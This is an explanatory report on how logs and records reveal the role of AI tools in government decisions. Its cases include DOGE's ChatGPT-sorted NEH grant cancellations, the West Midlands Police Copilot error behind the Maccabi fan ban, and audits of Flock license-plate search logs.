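The evidence about ChatGPT in McMahon's opinion came from spreadsheets, sworn testimony and facts that the government admitted, not from a ChatGPT log. The most important spreadsheet came from Fox's files. It has the prompt in 1,162 rows, along with the grant descriptions and ChatGPT's answers, so it served as an accidental content log. If Fox had typed the descriptions into a chat window and copied out only "yes" or "no", the prompt might have been lost.

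Keeping ChatGPT's original answers also let the court check Fox's sworn testimony. In the *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026), Fox said of the rationales, "We made edits on every single one." Asked who wrote one of them, he said that he did, and that OpenAI's model wrote "portions of it, maybe". McMahon compared the files and found that Fox had pasted ChatGPT's rationales word for word into the lists of grants. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. A stored first draft allows the same kind of comparison for a police report.

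A proper log would still have been more useful than the spreadsheet, which doesn't appear to identify the model version or the time of each exchange, or to show whether Fox ran any description more than once. According to ACLS, the prompt also prohibited the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". But the answer about the plastics industry begins with "This description", and the one about veterans in West Texas with "This initiative". Either ChatGPT didn't follow the instruction or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. The answer about plastics is also about 180 characters long, well over the limit, so nobody seems to have checked whether ChatGPT was following the instructions.

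There may never have been an ordinary chat history to recover. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked Fox why he had used OpenAI's model, he talked about Excel formulas and ended his answer with "I don't know why." The mention of Excel suggests that he may have called the model from inside the spreadsheet.

### The lost Signal messages

Other evidence did disappear. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Fox testified that he had used it on a personal phone to communicate with Cavanaugh and other colleagues, and that the app had deleted the messages. He had never searched the phone for this case, saying it contained nothing about NEH. By then he had left the government and returned his work laptops.

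ACLS and two other associations asked for sanctions under Rule 37(e). McMahon criticized the officials for failing to preserve messages and assumed that the rule applied, but denied the request. The plaintiffs had already won on the existing record, which McMahon called "damning enough without the deleted Signal messages," so losing the messages had not harmed their case. The judge also found no proof that anyone had used Signal to keep evidence from the plaintiffs, and Fox and Cavanaugh used it because their colleagues did.

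This reasoning is sound for the NEH case, but it means that Rule 37(e) helps least when a plaintiff has either overwhelming evidence or almost none. The loss doesn't harm a plaintiff with overwhelming evidence, while one with almost none, like an applicant who holds only a refusal letter, can't easily say what the lost material would have proved. An agency that lets its chats expire runs little risk in either case.

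### What the AI evidence changed

The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Under the Constitution, an AI's classifications count as the government's own once the government adopts them in an official action. An agency that follows a chatbot's advice would therefore have trouble blaming the vendor or the model for a constitutional violation.

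But the judgment rests on several legal grounds, and most of them needed little help from ChatGPT:

| Legal ground | What the ChatGPT evidence added | What else supported it |
|---|---|---|
| The government punished a viewpoint (First Amendment) | The question used to select grants, and a written reason for each | Staff ratings, a public post by DOGE, and Cavanaugh's testimony that no grant related to DEI could be kept |
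| The government punished links to the previous administration (First Amendment) | Nothing | A spreadsheet called "Biden Grants" and McDonald's testimony about wanting a "clean slate" |
| The government discriminated by race, religion, sex and other traits (equal protection) | Hundreds of reasons based on such traits | Fox's list of search words and his testimony |
| DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants | Further proof that DOGE's staff controlled the selection | McDonald's email, the rejection of his advice, and Fox's role in sending the notices |
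| The decisions were arbitrary (APA) | Probably a great deal | The court did not rule on this ground |

In 2025, before anyone outside the government knew that ChatGPT had been used, McMahon found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on the viewpoint claim and temporarily blocked the cancellations. That claim would therefore very probably have succeeded without the ChatGPT evidence. At the same stage, she found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on the claim that DOGE lacked authority. That changed after discovery, but mainly because of emails and testimony about who was in charge.

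ChatGPT's answers mattered most to the discrimination claim, which the plaintiffs added only after discovery. The answers showed many projects labeled as DEI for their connection to Black, Asian American or Jewish people, or to women. They also led to some of the most damaging testimony, because lawyers could read an answer aloud and ask Fox whether he agreed. When asked why a film about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, Fox said, "It's focused on a singular race." Without the answers, the plaintiffs would still have had Fox's search words, but their case would probably have been narrower.

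The obviously wrong labels, such as the one for the laws of Rome, mattered little because the government may not punish a viewpoint even if it misidentifies who holds it. The court therefore didn't need to decide which labels were correct. Such errors would matter much more under the APA, where a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a reasonable explanation. McMahon left the APA claim undecided, partly because recent Supreme Court orders have made it uncertain whether trial courts can hear such claims about grants. Most people who challenge an ordinary refusal would rely on the APA, so a log of the AI's errors could be more useful to them than it was in the NEH case.

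Because DOGE had run the same process with a fixed prompt on every grant holder, the judge could also decide all their claims together, including those of grant holders who had never sued. If an immigration office asked its chatbot the same flawed question in a thousand cases, a log showing this would help the applicants bring a joint case.

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform every affected grant holder in writing. The judgment doesn't require immediate payment. The government had 60 days, until July 6, 2026, to appeal. It isn't clear whether the government did, and no appeals court seems to have ruled on the judgment.

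### What the government could lawfully have destroyed

Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", which is very close to the wording of the National Archives' rule on intermediary records. If Fox had deleted the spreadsheet with the prompt on April 2, once the final list was ready, a records officer who overlooked the rule's exclusion for evidence of decision-making might have approved the deletion.

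The deletion would probably have been unlawful. The final list contained many of ChatGPT's sentences but apparently not the prompt, and McDonald would not have learned from it that a chatbot had written them. That made the spreadsheet the best evidence of how DOGE had made its selection, so the rule does not cover it. Fox could probably have discarded a few trial prompts used only to get the format right. The "no" answers were also worth keeping, because the contrast between the two veterans' projects depends on one of them.

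The duty to preserve evidence would have been a second obstacle to deleting the spreadsheet, even if the retention schedule allowed it. Canceling more than 1,400 grants in three days made a lawsuit foreseeable, and the first was filed on May 1. The spreadsheet was plainly relevant to a likely case by the time the cancellation notices went out.

DOGE's unusual status makes the first point less certain. The government has argued in other cases that DOGE only advises the president and is not an agency under freedom of information law. If its files were presidential records, the National Archives' schedules for agencies would not apply to them. But Fox was formally a GSA employee, and the plaintiffs' lawyer believed the spreadsheet had come from Fox's GSA computer, so the ordinary federal records rules probably covered it.

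If Fox had deleted the file anyway, the plaintiffs would probably still have won, but perhaps nobody would have learned about ChatGPT. The rationales would have looked like the work of a careless official. Only questioning under oath, or a copy of the exchange held by OpenAI or in the government's security logs, could have revealed where they came from.

### Whether AI conversations are privileged

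Even if a chat survives, the party that has it may refuse to hand it over. The two most important protections are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product rule, which covers material prepared because of a lawsuit. In February 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results on conversations with chatbots.

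In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman accused of fraud used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to work through his possible defenses and later shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 30 documents recording these conversations, and Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use them. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and because Heppner could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose conversations to the authorities. The documents weren't protected as work product either, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude. Rakoff left open whether the result would differ if they had.

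In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the company demanded records of this use. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti, in Michigan, refused to order her to hand them over. He treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, so typing her thoughts into it did not reveal them to her opponent, and they remained protected as work product.

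Differences between the two cases partly explain the different rulings. Warner represented herself in a civil case, and the civil rule expressly protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. Heppner's case was criminal, and he had lawyers but didn't involve them. The judges did disagree about confidentiality. Rakoff thought the chatbot company's terms mattered, while Patti thought disclosure to a software tool was harmless. Neither ruling binds other courts.

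Whether a government log is protected will usually depend on when and why it was created. An officer who asks a chatbot to draft a routine refusal is not seeking legal advice or preparing for a lawsuit, so neither protection applies. Prompts that an agency's lawyer writes to plan its defense are much more likely to be protected, especially in an enterprise product whose contract keeps them confidential. The Kingsland city manager's chat about the missed public hearing would fall in between. He was not consulting a lawyer, but if he expected the environmental group to sue, the city might have argued that the chat was work product. The city would now struggle to make that argument because it has released the log.

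An agency can also claim the deliberative process privilege, but in a lawsuit a judge can order disclosure if the other side's need for the evidence is strong enough.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

Courts can also order vendors to preserve their copies, as one did when The New York Times and other news organizations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The news organizations wanted to search users' conversations for instances of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and worried that the evidence was being deleted.

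On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use through OpenAI's programming interface. It did not affect the version for educational institutions, ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers with an agreement under which OpenAI stores nothing. OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved and to keep preserving chats from accounts that the news organizations had identified.

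For those four and a half months, officials' chats on unofficial accounts were better preserved than many on official ones. If a city employee deleted a conversation from a free account in June 2025, OpenAI had to keep a copy, but if a federal employee deleted one from ChatGPT Enterprise, the agency's ordinary retention setting applied. The saved copies were only for the copyright case, so a journalist or a refused applicant would have needed a separate court order to get them from OpenAI.

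The news organizations later obtained a different set of conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing details that identified users. OpenAI objected that almost all the chats were irrelevant to the case and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the limits on who could see the chats protected users well enough.

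All of these chats predate the preservation order, so OpenAI must have kept them in the ordinary course of business. The sample may include some government work, since many officials used free accounts in those years. Removing names and addresses from a chat doesn't necessarily hide whose case it concerns, especially if an official pasted in a resident's whole complaint.

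## Reconstructing what happened after an AI error

In October 2025, West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham in England, gave a safety panel a report citing a football match that never happened. The chief constable twice denied to Parliament that AI was responsible, then admitted that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot. Nobody had sued, so no judge could order the force to hand over its records. Inspectors, a parliamentary committee and a police watchdog worked out most of what had happened, largely from emails, recordings and interviews.

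### An order of work

An investigator who finds a false statement in an official document can work through six steps:

1. Freeze the logs. Suspend automatic deletion, as for a litigation hold, and save emails, drafts and notes too. Ask everyone who worked on the document at once which AI tools and accounts they used.
2. Fix the timeline. Put every draft, meeting and decision in order, and mark where each false statement first appears.
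3. Match each false statement to an output. Take the statements one at a time, since an AI that invented one of them may have had nothing to do with the next.
4. Trace who relied on it. Follow the statement from the output through every person who copied, repeated or approved it.
5. Interview those people. Start with open questions, such as "How did you find this?", before showing them any records.
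6. Test whether the decision would have changed. Take out the false statement, look at what the decision-makers still had in front of them, and check whether they had already made up their minds.

Investigators first collect the logs, which may be deleted within days. They leave full interviews until late, when they already have the emails and can tell a mistaken answer from a correct one.

If a statement matches no output in the log, it came from a person, another document or an exchange that was not logged. If it does match, the investigator should look for the same error elsewhere. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) describes an inquiry into a Derbyshire officer who allegedly used AI to create evidence, which already covers a number of cases.

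An agency can bring in an outsider to reconstruct what happened, as Bellingham did over its software contract. West Midlands Police at first relied on its own answers.

### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. A Safety Advisory Group run by the city council advises on conditions for such events. On October 16, after hearing from the police, it advised giving Maccabi's fans no tickets. The decision drew heavy criticism, and the group met again on October 24 with a written police report. According to the report, Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place.

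Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, traced the false match through the force's planning in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate, gave the fullest account of the other errors in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. Cooke's team reviewed about 200 documents from the police, the council, national policing bodies and the Dutch police, held 20 interviews, and watched recordings of four police planning meetings and two meetings of the advisory group.

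British police put a "gold" commander in charge of strategy for a large operation and a "silver" commander in charge of the plan. The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 5, 2025 | The force's intelligence manager uses Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in the UK and emails the result to the silver commander |
| September 17 | The intelligence manager includes the false match in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
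| October 1 | Police speak to Dutch commanders by video about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| October 10 | The gold commander sends the advisory group a letter with several inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| October 16 | The advisory group recommends barring away fans |
| October 24 | The group reconsiders, using the written report with the false match |
| December 1 | Guildford tells the committee that the match came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
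| January 6, 2026 | Guildford tells the committee, "We do not use AI" |
| January 9 | Guildford learns about the Copilot search |
| January 14 | Guildford's correction and Cooke's letter become public |
| January 19 | The police conduct watchdog opens an investigation |
| February 22 | The committee publishes its report |
| August 26 | The watchdog announces that it has notified five people that it is investigating their conduct |

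MPs had asked the right question early. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) recounts that Paul Kohler asked on December 1 whether the force had done an AI search and put the result in its report. Guildford answered, "No, not at all." In January the committee's chair asked whether the force had used Google's AI function, and Guildford replied that, from what staff had said, it was just a Google search.

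### How Copilot came to light

Guildford told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee said the false match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford reported learning the same thing on January 9, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate. That was 126 days after the search and 39 days after Kohler's question.

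The published accounts don't mention a Copilot log. Guildford gave an exact date for the search, which could equally have come from a log or from the email sent that day. The prompt and the full answer are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Copilot invented the match on its own or the prompt already suggested West Ham.

The force may well have had a log. A policy shared by Kent and Essex police states that authorized staff can view and audit Copilot prompts through Microsoft's compliance software. That applies to the workplace version. *Police still using AI tool despite inaccurate evidence* (Harris, 2026) reports that some police told Sky News they used Microsoft's free consumer version. A chat in a personal account would not normally appear in the force's records. Nobody has said publicly which version the intelligence manager used.

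Even a workplace chat might have been deleted by the time anyone looked. Under the retention periods of two other British public bodies, a chat from September 5 would have lasted until September 12 at the ICO, before the October meetings began, and until March 4, 2026, at NHS England.

Several things could plausibly explain the delay. The explanation about Google was partly true, because the force's football officer had searched Google as well as the intelligence manager using Copilot. Anyone who asked only the football officer would have heard about Google and might have stopped there. The September 5 email could have led back to the intelligence manager, whether or not it mentioned Copilot, but apparently nobody followed it up in time for either hearing.

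The person who used Copilot may also have had a reason to keep quiet. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites evidence from the force suggesting that the use was unauthorized and that staff did not initially disclose it to Guildford. People within the force knew about it by January 6. The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, but had shown "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity" after being asked directly about AI.

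Even without a log, someone could have found that the broader claim, "We do not use AI," was false. The JC, a Jewish newspaper based in London, found minutes of an ethics panel meeting on September 17, the day of the first gold meeting. An assistant chief constable told the panel that the force had already written a policy on Copilot access and permitted uses. The force was still planning training and intended the tool for office-based support staff. With a list of Copilot users, Guildford would have known whom to ask before the January hearing.

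### Tracing each false statement

Cooke checked statements in the police report individually against Dutch official reports and interviews with Dutch police. This is the third step in the order of work, done without a published log:

| Statement in the police report | What the inspectors found | Where it probably came from |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
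| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said they deployed 1,200 | Possibly a confusion with a match in Paris, which Dutch police said they had mentioned |
| More than 200 traveling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Unclear |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group | Unclear, possibly Copilot |
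| Fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential areas | Unclear, possibly Copilot |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Unclear |

The figure of 5,000 officers shows why an investigator has to examine each statement separately. Guildford called it a "professional assumption", and the Dutch account offers an ordinary explanation, although the figure looks like a typical chatbot error. The force's records of the October 1 video call gave a third figure, about 2,000.

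Nobody recorded that call. The officer who attended took notes by hand, turned them into an email on October 9 and threw the notes away. The inspectors therefore could not establish what the Dutch police had said. A complete AI log would not have shown this either, but it could have ruled out the Dutch police as the source of any false claim that appeared in a Copilot answer before October 1.

The committee went further than Cooke in attributing errors to AI. It saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had come from a Copilot query, and found that some information in the gold commander's October 10 letter came from an AI search. It did not specify which claims. The confidential evidence could be a log, a saved answer or a witness's account, which would deserve different amounts of trust.

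The force could also have caught these errors. It had reviewed official Dutch reports that contradicted the claim about the river. Some of the information in its report had not gone through its intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. Several people passed each claim on without checking it, whoever first produced it.

### Confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both the force's assessments and how strongly it argued for them. Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, reports that the inspectorate defines this bias as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming existing beliefs.

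Most of the evidence for this finding is outside any chat. The errors about Amsterdam consistently made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous. The force consulted Dutch police but apparently not police in other countries where the club had played more recently. It also failed to consult representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban. It had intelligence that some local people were talking about arming themselves against the visitors, but the committee found that the force's presentations focused heavily on the risk from the fans.

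An interaction log doesn't show that someone failed to make a phone call, so the inspectors had to find the bias by comparing what the force wrote with what it could have known, and its briefings to the advisory group with its public statements. The prompts could still have hinted at bias, for example if someone had asked Copilot only about violence by Maccabi's fans.

Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the police recommendation, and described the imbalance in the force's communications as carelessness rather than deliberate distortion.

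### Whether the ban depended on the AI

The false West Ham match probably had little effect on the decision to ban Maccabi's fans. It entered the force's planning in September, when commanders still wanted to accommodate the fans. They changed their position after the October 1 call and a review of Dutch reports. The advisory group decided on the ban on October 16, after two spoken briefings. Cooke considered the briefings not materially inaccurate, apart from one discrepancy about flags. The match appeared only in the report written for the next meeting.

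It is harder to rule out an effect from the claims about Amsterdam. The committee calls the force's assessment of those events the "tipping point", and some of the assessment's key claims came from Copilot. Whether those claims could have had an effect depends on when someone ran the query, and that date isn't public.

If Copilot gave its answer in September, the answer could have helped turn the commanders against the away fans. If it gave the answer on October 9 or 10, the commanders had already told the advisory group their preference, and the group's chair had just asked for a clearer rationale. Copilot would then have supplied arguments for a position the force already held, although those arguments could still have swayed the group on October 16. The timestamp on one log entry would show which of these happened.

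The group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration" for the October 24 meeting, so the written report may have helped keep the ban in place even though it could not have caused the original decision. Cooke also thought the inaccuracies, including those the commanders did not repeat aloud, would have been in their minds when they made their recommendation. At most, the public evidence supports the conclusion that AI supplied some of the false claims behind the ban. It doesn't show that the fans would have received tickets without those claims.

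### Notices to five people

Guildford retired within days of Cooke's letter, after the Home Secretary declared a loss of confidence in him. Cooke had been careful to describe the review as an inspection of the force, not an investigation of individuals. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) was responsible for investigating individuals. When it opened its investigation, IOPC (2026) noted that the force itself had referred a senior officer and a staff member over the use of AI.

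By August the investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, including intelligence research, emails and messages. IOPC (2026) announced that it had served notices on Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It found an indication that Guildford may have committed gross misconduct by failing to ensure enough scrutiny of the report. It also found an indication that the staff member and a senior officer who led work on the report may have committed gross misconduct. The other two officers face investigation for possible misconduct.

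The allegation against the staff member is that they found inaccurate information through AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Most of the other allegations concern people who wrote, approved or oversaw documents that contained errors. The allegations are not findings of guilt, and the IOPC stresses that the notices may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

The force's acting chief constable, Scott Green, switched Copilot off in January and told a public meeting that it would stay off until there was greater oversight, according to The JC. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reports that it was still off in early March. Harris found that at least 21 other English forces were still using Copilot in February. An agency that switches off a tool during an investigation should export the tool's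 logs first, in case closing accounts deletes them.

The force's wider problem with records will take longer to fix. In *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, Joyce (2026) gave the force's information governance "minimal assurance", the lowest of four ratings, and identified poor record keeping as a common cause of weaknesses across many audits. Joyce still gave the force "reasonable assurance" overall. The internal auditors had done no work on the football match.

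### Body-camera video in Chicago

In a Chicago case, video revealed the use of AI without anyone having to admit it. In November 2025, federal judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote, she described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a narrative for a use-of-force report from a brief description and several images.

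Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT this way further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the footage. The cameras recorded both the agent using ChatGPT and at least some of the events the reports were supposed to describe, so Ellis did not have to rely on people's accounts of what had happened, as Cooke did with the meeting.

The footage was strong evidence that the agent had used AI, and comparing it with the reports was a good way to find inaccuracies. But the footage was much weaker evidence of which inaccuracies the AI had caused, and the footnote doesn't trace any particular false sentence to ChatGPT. To do that, as with Draft One, an investigator would need both the AI's draft and the submitted report, and ideally the agent's prompts.

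The discovery also depended on luck. An agent could have used ChatGPT later, with the camera off, and submitted the same report with no video of the chatbot. The footage of the encounter would still have exposed the report's false statements about it, but the judge would have had no reason to suspect AI.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps identify targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance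 on AI.

Those explanations call for different records:

| Possible cause | Record that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| The school was already on a target list because of old intelligence | The target's file, with the date and source of each entry |
| Maven recommended it on the basis of old images | The recommendation, the images behind it and their dates |
| Someone or something raised a doubt and others ignored it | The warning, its recipients and what they did next |
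| A person approved the target without a real check | The time between recommendation and approval, and the files that the person opened |

Only the recorded times for this particular target would show how long anyone spent on it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that pace doesn't establish that nobody checked the building properly, because many teams may have worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets months earlier.

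The military doesn't seem to have published any record of what Maven recommended in Minab, or even a description of what the system logs. The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for "traceable" systems with auditable methods and data sources. They require that "relevant personnel" understand these systems, but not that the public does. It isn't known whether anyone preserved the Maven records for this strike, or whether the system kept the recommendation as users saw it.

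Military investigators with the right clearance and the department's inspector general could presumably examine whatever records survive. Congressional committees can demand a briefing or documents, although the department may resist. Journalists can file a freedom of information request, but the law exempts properly classified material. The families of the children have no obvious way to obtain the records.

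The companies' public statements don't establish what happened either. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. Without the records, outsiders can't confirm or refute this. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

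By November 26, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings. The public case for blaming AI therefore rests on what officials told reporters. Their accounts may be right, but old intelligence could have put the school on a target list without Maven.

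## Auditing many uses at once with police license-plate search logs

The inspectors in Birmingham started from a known error. Finding errors or abuses that nobody has reported requires examining many uses at once. Nobody seems to have done this with chatbot logs on a national scale, but journalists, campaigners and a state government have done it with police search logs from Flock Safety, a company that runs a network of license-plate cameras.

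Flock has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States. AI software reads each passing car's plate and records details such as its make and color, and police can look up where a car has been. About 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). In August 2025, Flock told Congress that 75% of its customers had joined a national network whose members can search each other's data, as Dodds reports in *Inside the AI police tech firm*.

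An officer has to enter a reason for each search. The entry then goes into the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered, so a reporter investigating what police in Texas were looking for can ask a department in Illinois for its log.

### What the log records

Flock's logs come in three versions, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from a website that campaigns against the company:

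| Log | Searches it covers | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Organization audit | Those by the agency's own officers | Officer's name, plate, reason, case number, time, number of cameras |
| Network audit | Those by other agencies on this agency's cameras | The same fields, but without names and plates since December 2025 |
| Public portal file | Varies, if the agency publishes one | Usually the time, number of cameras and reason |

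The listed fields don't include the search result, so an auditor who sees that an officer looked up a plate can't tell whether the system found the car or where.

Officers can also describe what they want in ordinary words, which the log records in a "Text Prompt" field. In examples that Have I Been Flocked? published, a Flock employee searched for "person on skateboard" and "flatbed truck with lawn equipment". These entries are similar to a chatbot's content log, but they don't include the output.

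The site's founder, van Pelt (2025), says in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that Flock doesn't log searches it flags as problematic. If so, an officer whose search for "immigration" fails could try again with "theft", and only the second attempt would appear in the log.

### Immigration and abortion searches

In May 2025, reporters used the network log of a single police department, in Danville, Illinois, to show that local police were running searches for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. ICE had no contract with Flock. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports that anonymous researchers obtained the log through a records request and gave it to the reporters. The log covered June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*.

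The reporters found searches with listed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT" and asked police departments about them. They counted more than 4,000 lookups that state and local police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration purpose. Some of these lookups may have concerned serious crimes, so the figure isn't a count of attempted deportations.

Flock then stopped agencies in other states from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool After ICE and Abortion Searches* attributes this to its own reporting and a new Virginia law. Some departments also ran the same check on their own logs. In July 2025, police in Berkeley, California, found that outside agencies had searched the department's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (US Customs and Border Protection), according to the Berkeley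 Police Accountability Board (2026).

The abortion search also dates from May 2025, when an official in Johnson County, Texas, searched the previous month's records from 83,345 cameras on 6,809 agencies' networks and entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female." 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* traced the search through logs from Yakima and Prosser in Washington State and Mount Prospect in Illinois. Rose Terse, whose request for ChatGPT histories in Tacoma had turned up nothing, had obtained the two Washington logs.

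The sheriff said the woman's family had feared for her safety. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Flock Safety called the coverage misleading and said the county had never criminally investigated her. But documents EFF later obtained showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and consulted prosecutors about possible charges. The log showed what the official typed and how far the search reached, but testing the sheriff's explanation required other records.

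The same office used Draft One to help write a report on the incident, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. Draft One probably kept no copy of the AI's text at the time, but police departments across the country still had copies of the search entry.

### Twelve million searches

EFF used records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It looked for words such as "protest" and "No Kings", the name of a series of marches against the Trump administration, and compared the search dates with the dates of demonstrations. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected to protests. In a related analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a crime.

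A keyword search catches some entries that are easy to defend, such as the 22 searches police in Wichita, Kansas, logged over a tip that someone meant to cause harm during protests. It also misses entries with vague reasons such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query", which made up about 20% of the searches, or roughly 2.4 million.

Flock Safety's *Does Flock Enable Mass Surveillance?* dismisses such findings as isolated instances among millions of searches. The protest searches EFF identified make up fewer than one in 10,000 searches, so the data don't show that police mainly use the network to watch demonstrations. But neither Flock nor EFF can tell from the logged reasons what the 2.4 million vague searches were for.

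Checking the vague searches would be feasible if each agency reviewed its own. An average agency would have about 615 over the period, which would take around 100 hours to check at ten minutes each. If camera owners had to check the searches, a single nationwide search could lead to thousands of separate inquiries. An outside auditor could check a sample of each agency's answers against its case files.

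### The Illinois audit

A 2023 Illinois law prohibits sharing license-plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. After the Texas search became public, the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, audited a sample of 12 local police agencies. His office found that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois data through a pilot program unknown to the company's leadership, according to Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025).

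Giannoulias said that Flock had broken the law. Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, reports that Flock admitted its safeguards were weak but disputed the legal conclusion, and that the law sets no specific penalties. An Associated Press story in Newsday adds that Giannoulias didn't say CBP was looking for immigration-related information. The audit therefore showed that CBP had access to the data but didn't show that it misused the data. Still, Flock paused its federal pilot programs nationwide, and the city of Evanston decided to shut off its 19 cameras.

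Counting searches was enough to expose unwanted access in Pflugerville, Texas, where officials had told residents that nationwide sharing was off. A resident's records request showed that 459 outside agencies had searched the city's cameras nearly 1.6 million times in six months, compared with 5,078 searches by the city's own police. The city ended its deal with Flock, according to Hoodline's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (2026). Residents elsewhere can also request Flock's list of sharing partners and its log of administrative changes, which would show when an agency turned sharing on.

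Another weakness of the logs is that a user name identifies an account, so investigators still have to establish who was using it. Police in Oak Park, Illinois, discovered 28 searches for "immigration violation" from the account of a Palos Heights police detective. A federal drug agent had run them using the detective's password. Text messages between the two, which reporters obtained through another records request, helped to show this. Palos Heights disciplined the detective.

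### What "investigation" hid

By August 2026 at least 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions over misuse of license-plate readers, often to track current or former partners. In one case, prosecutors allege that a Milwaukee officer searched 179 times for a woman he was dating and her former partner. He entered "investigation" every time, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* (2026).

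Internal investigations uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases in an earlier count. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing cities over the cameras, reports that most were discovered after victims went to the police. In Milwaukee, the two people looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked. Reporters uncovered other cases, including one in Indian River County, Florida, after noticing unusual patterns in public search logs.

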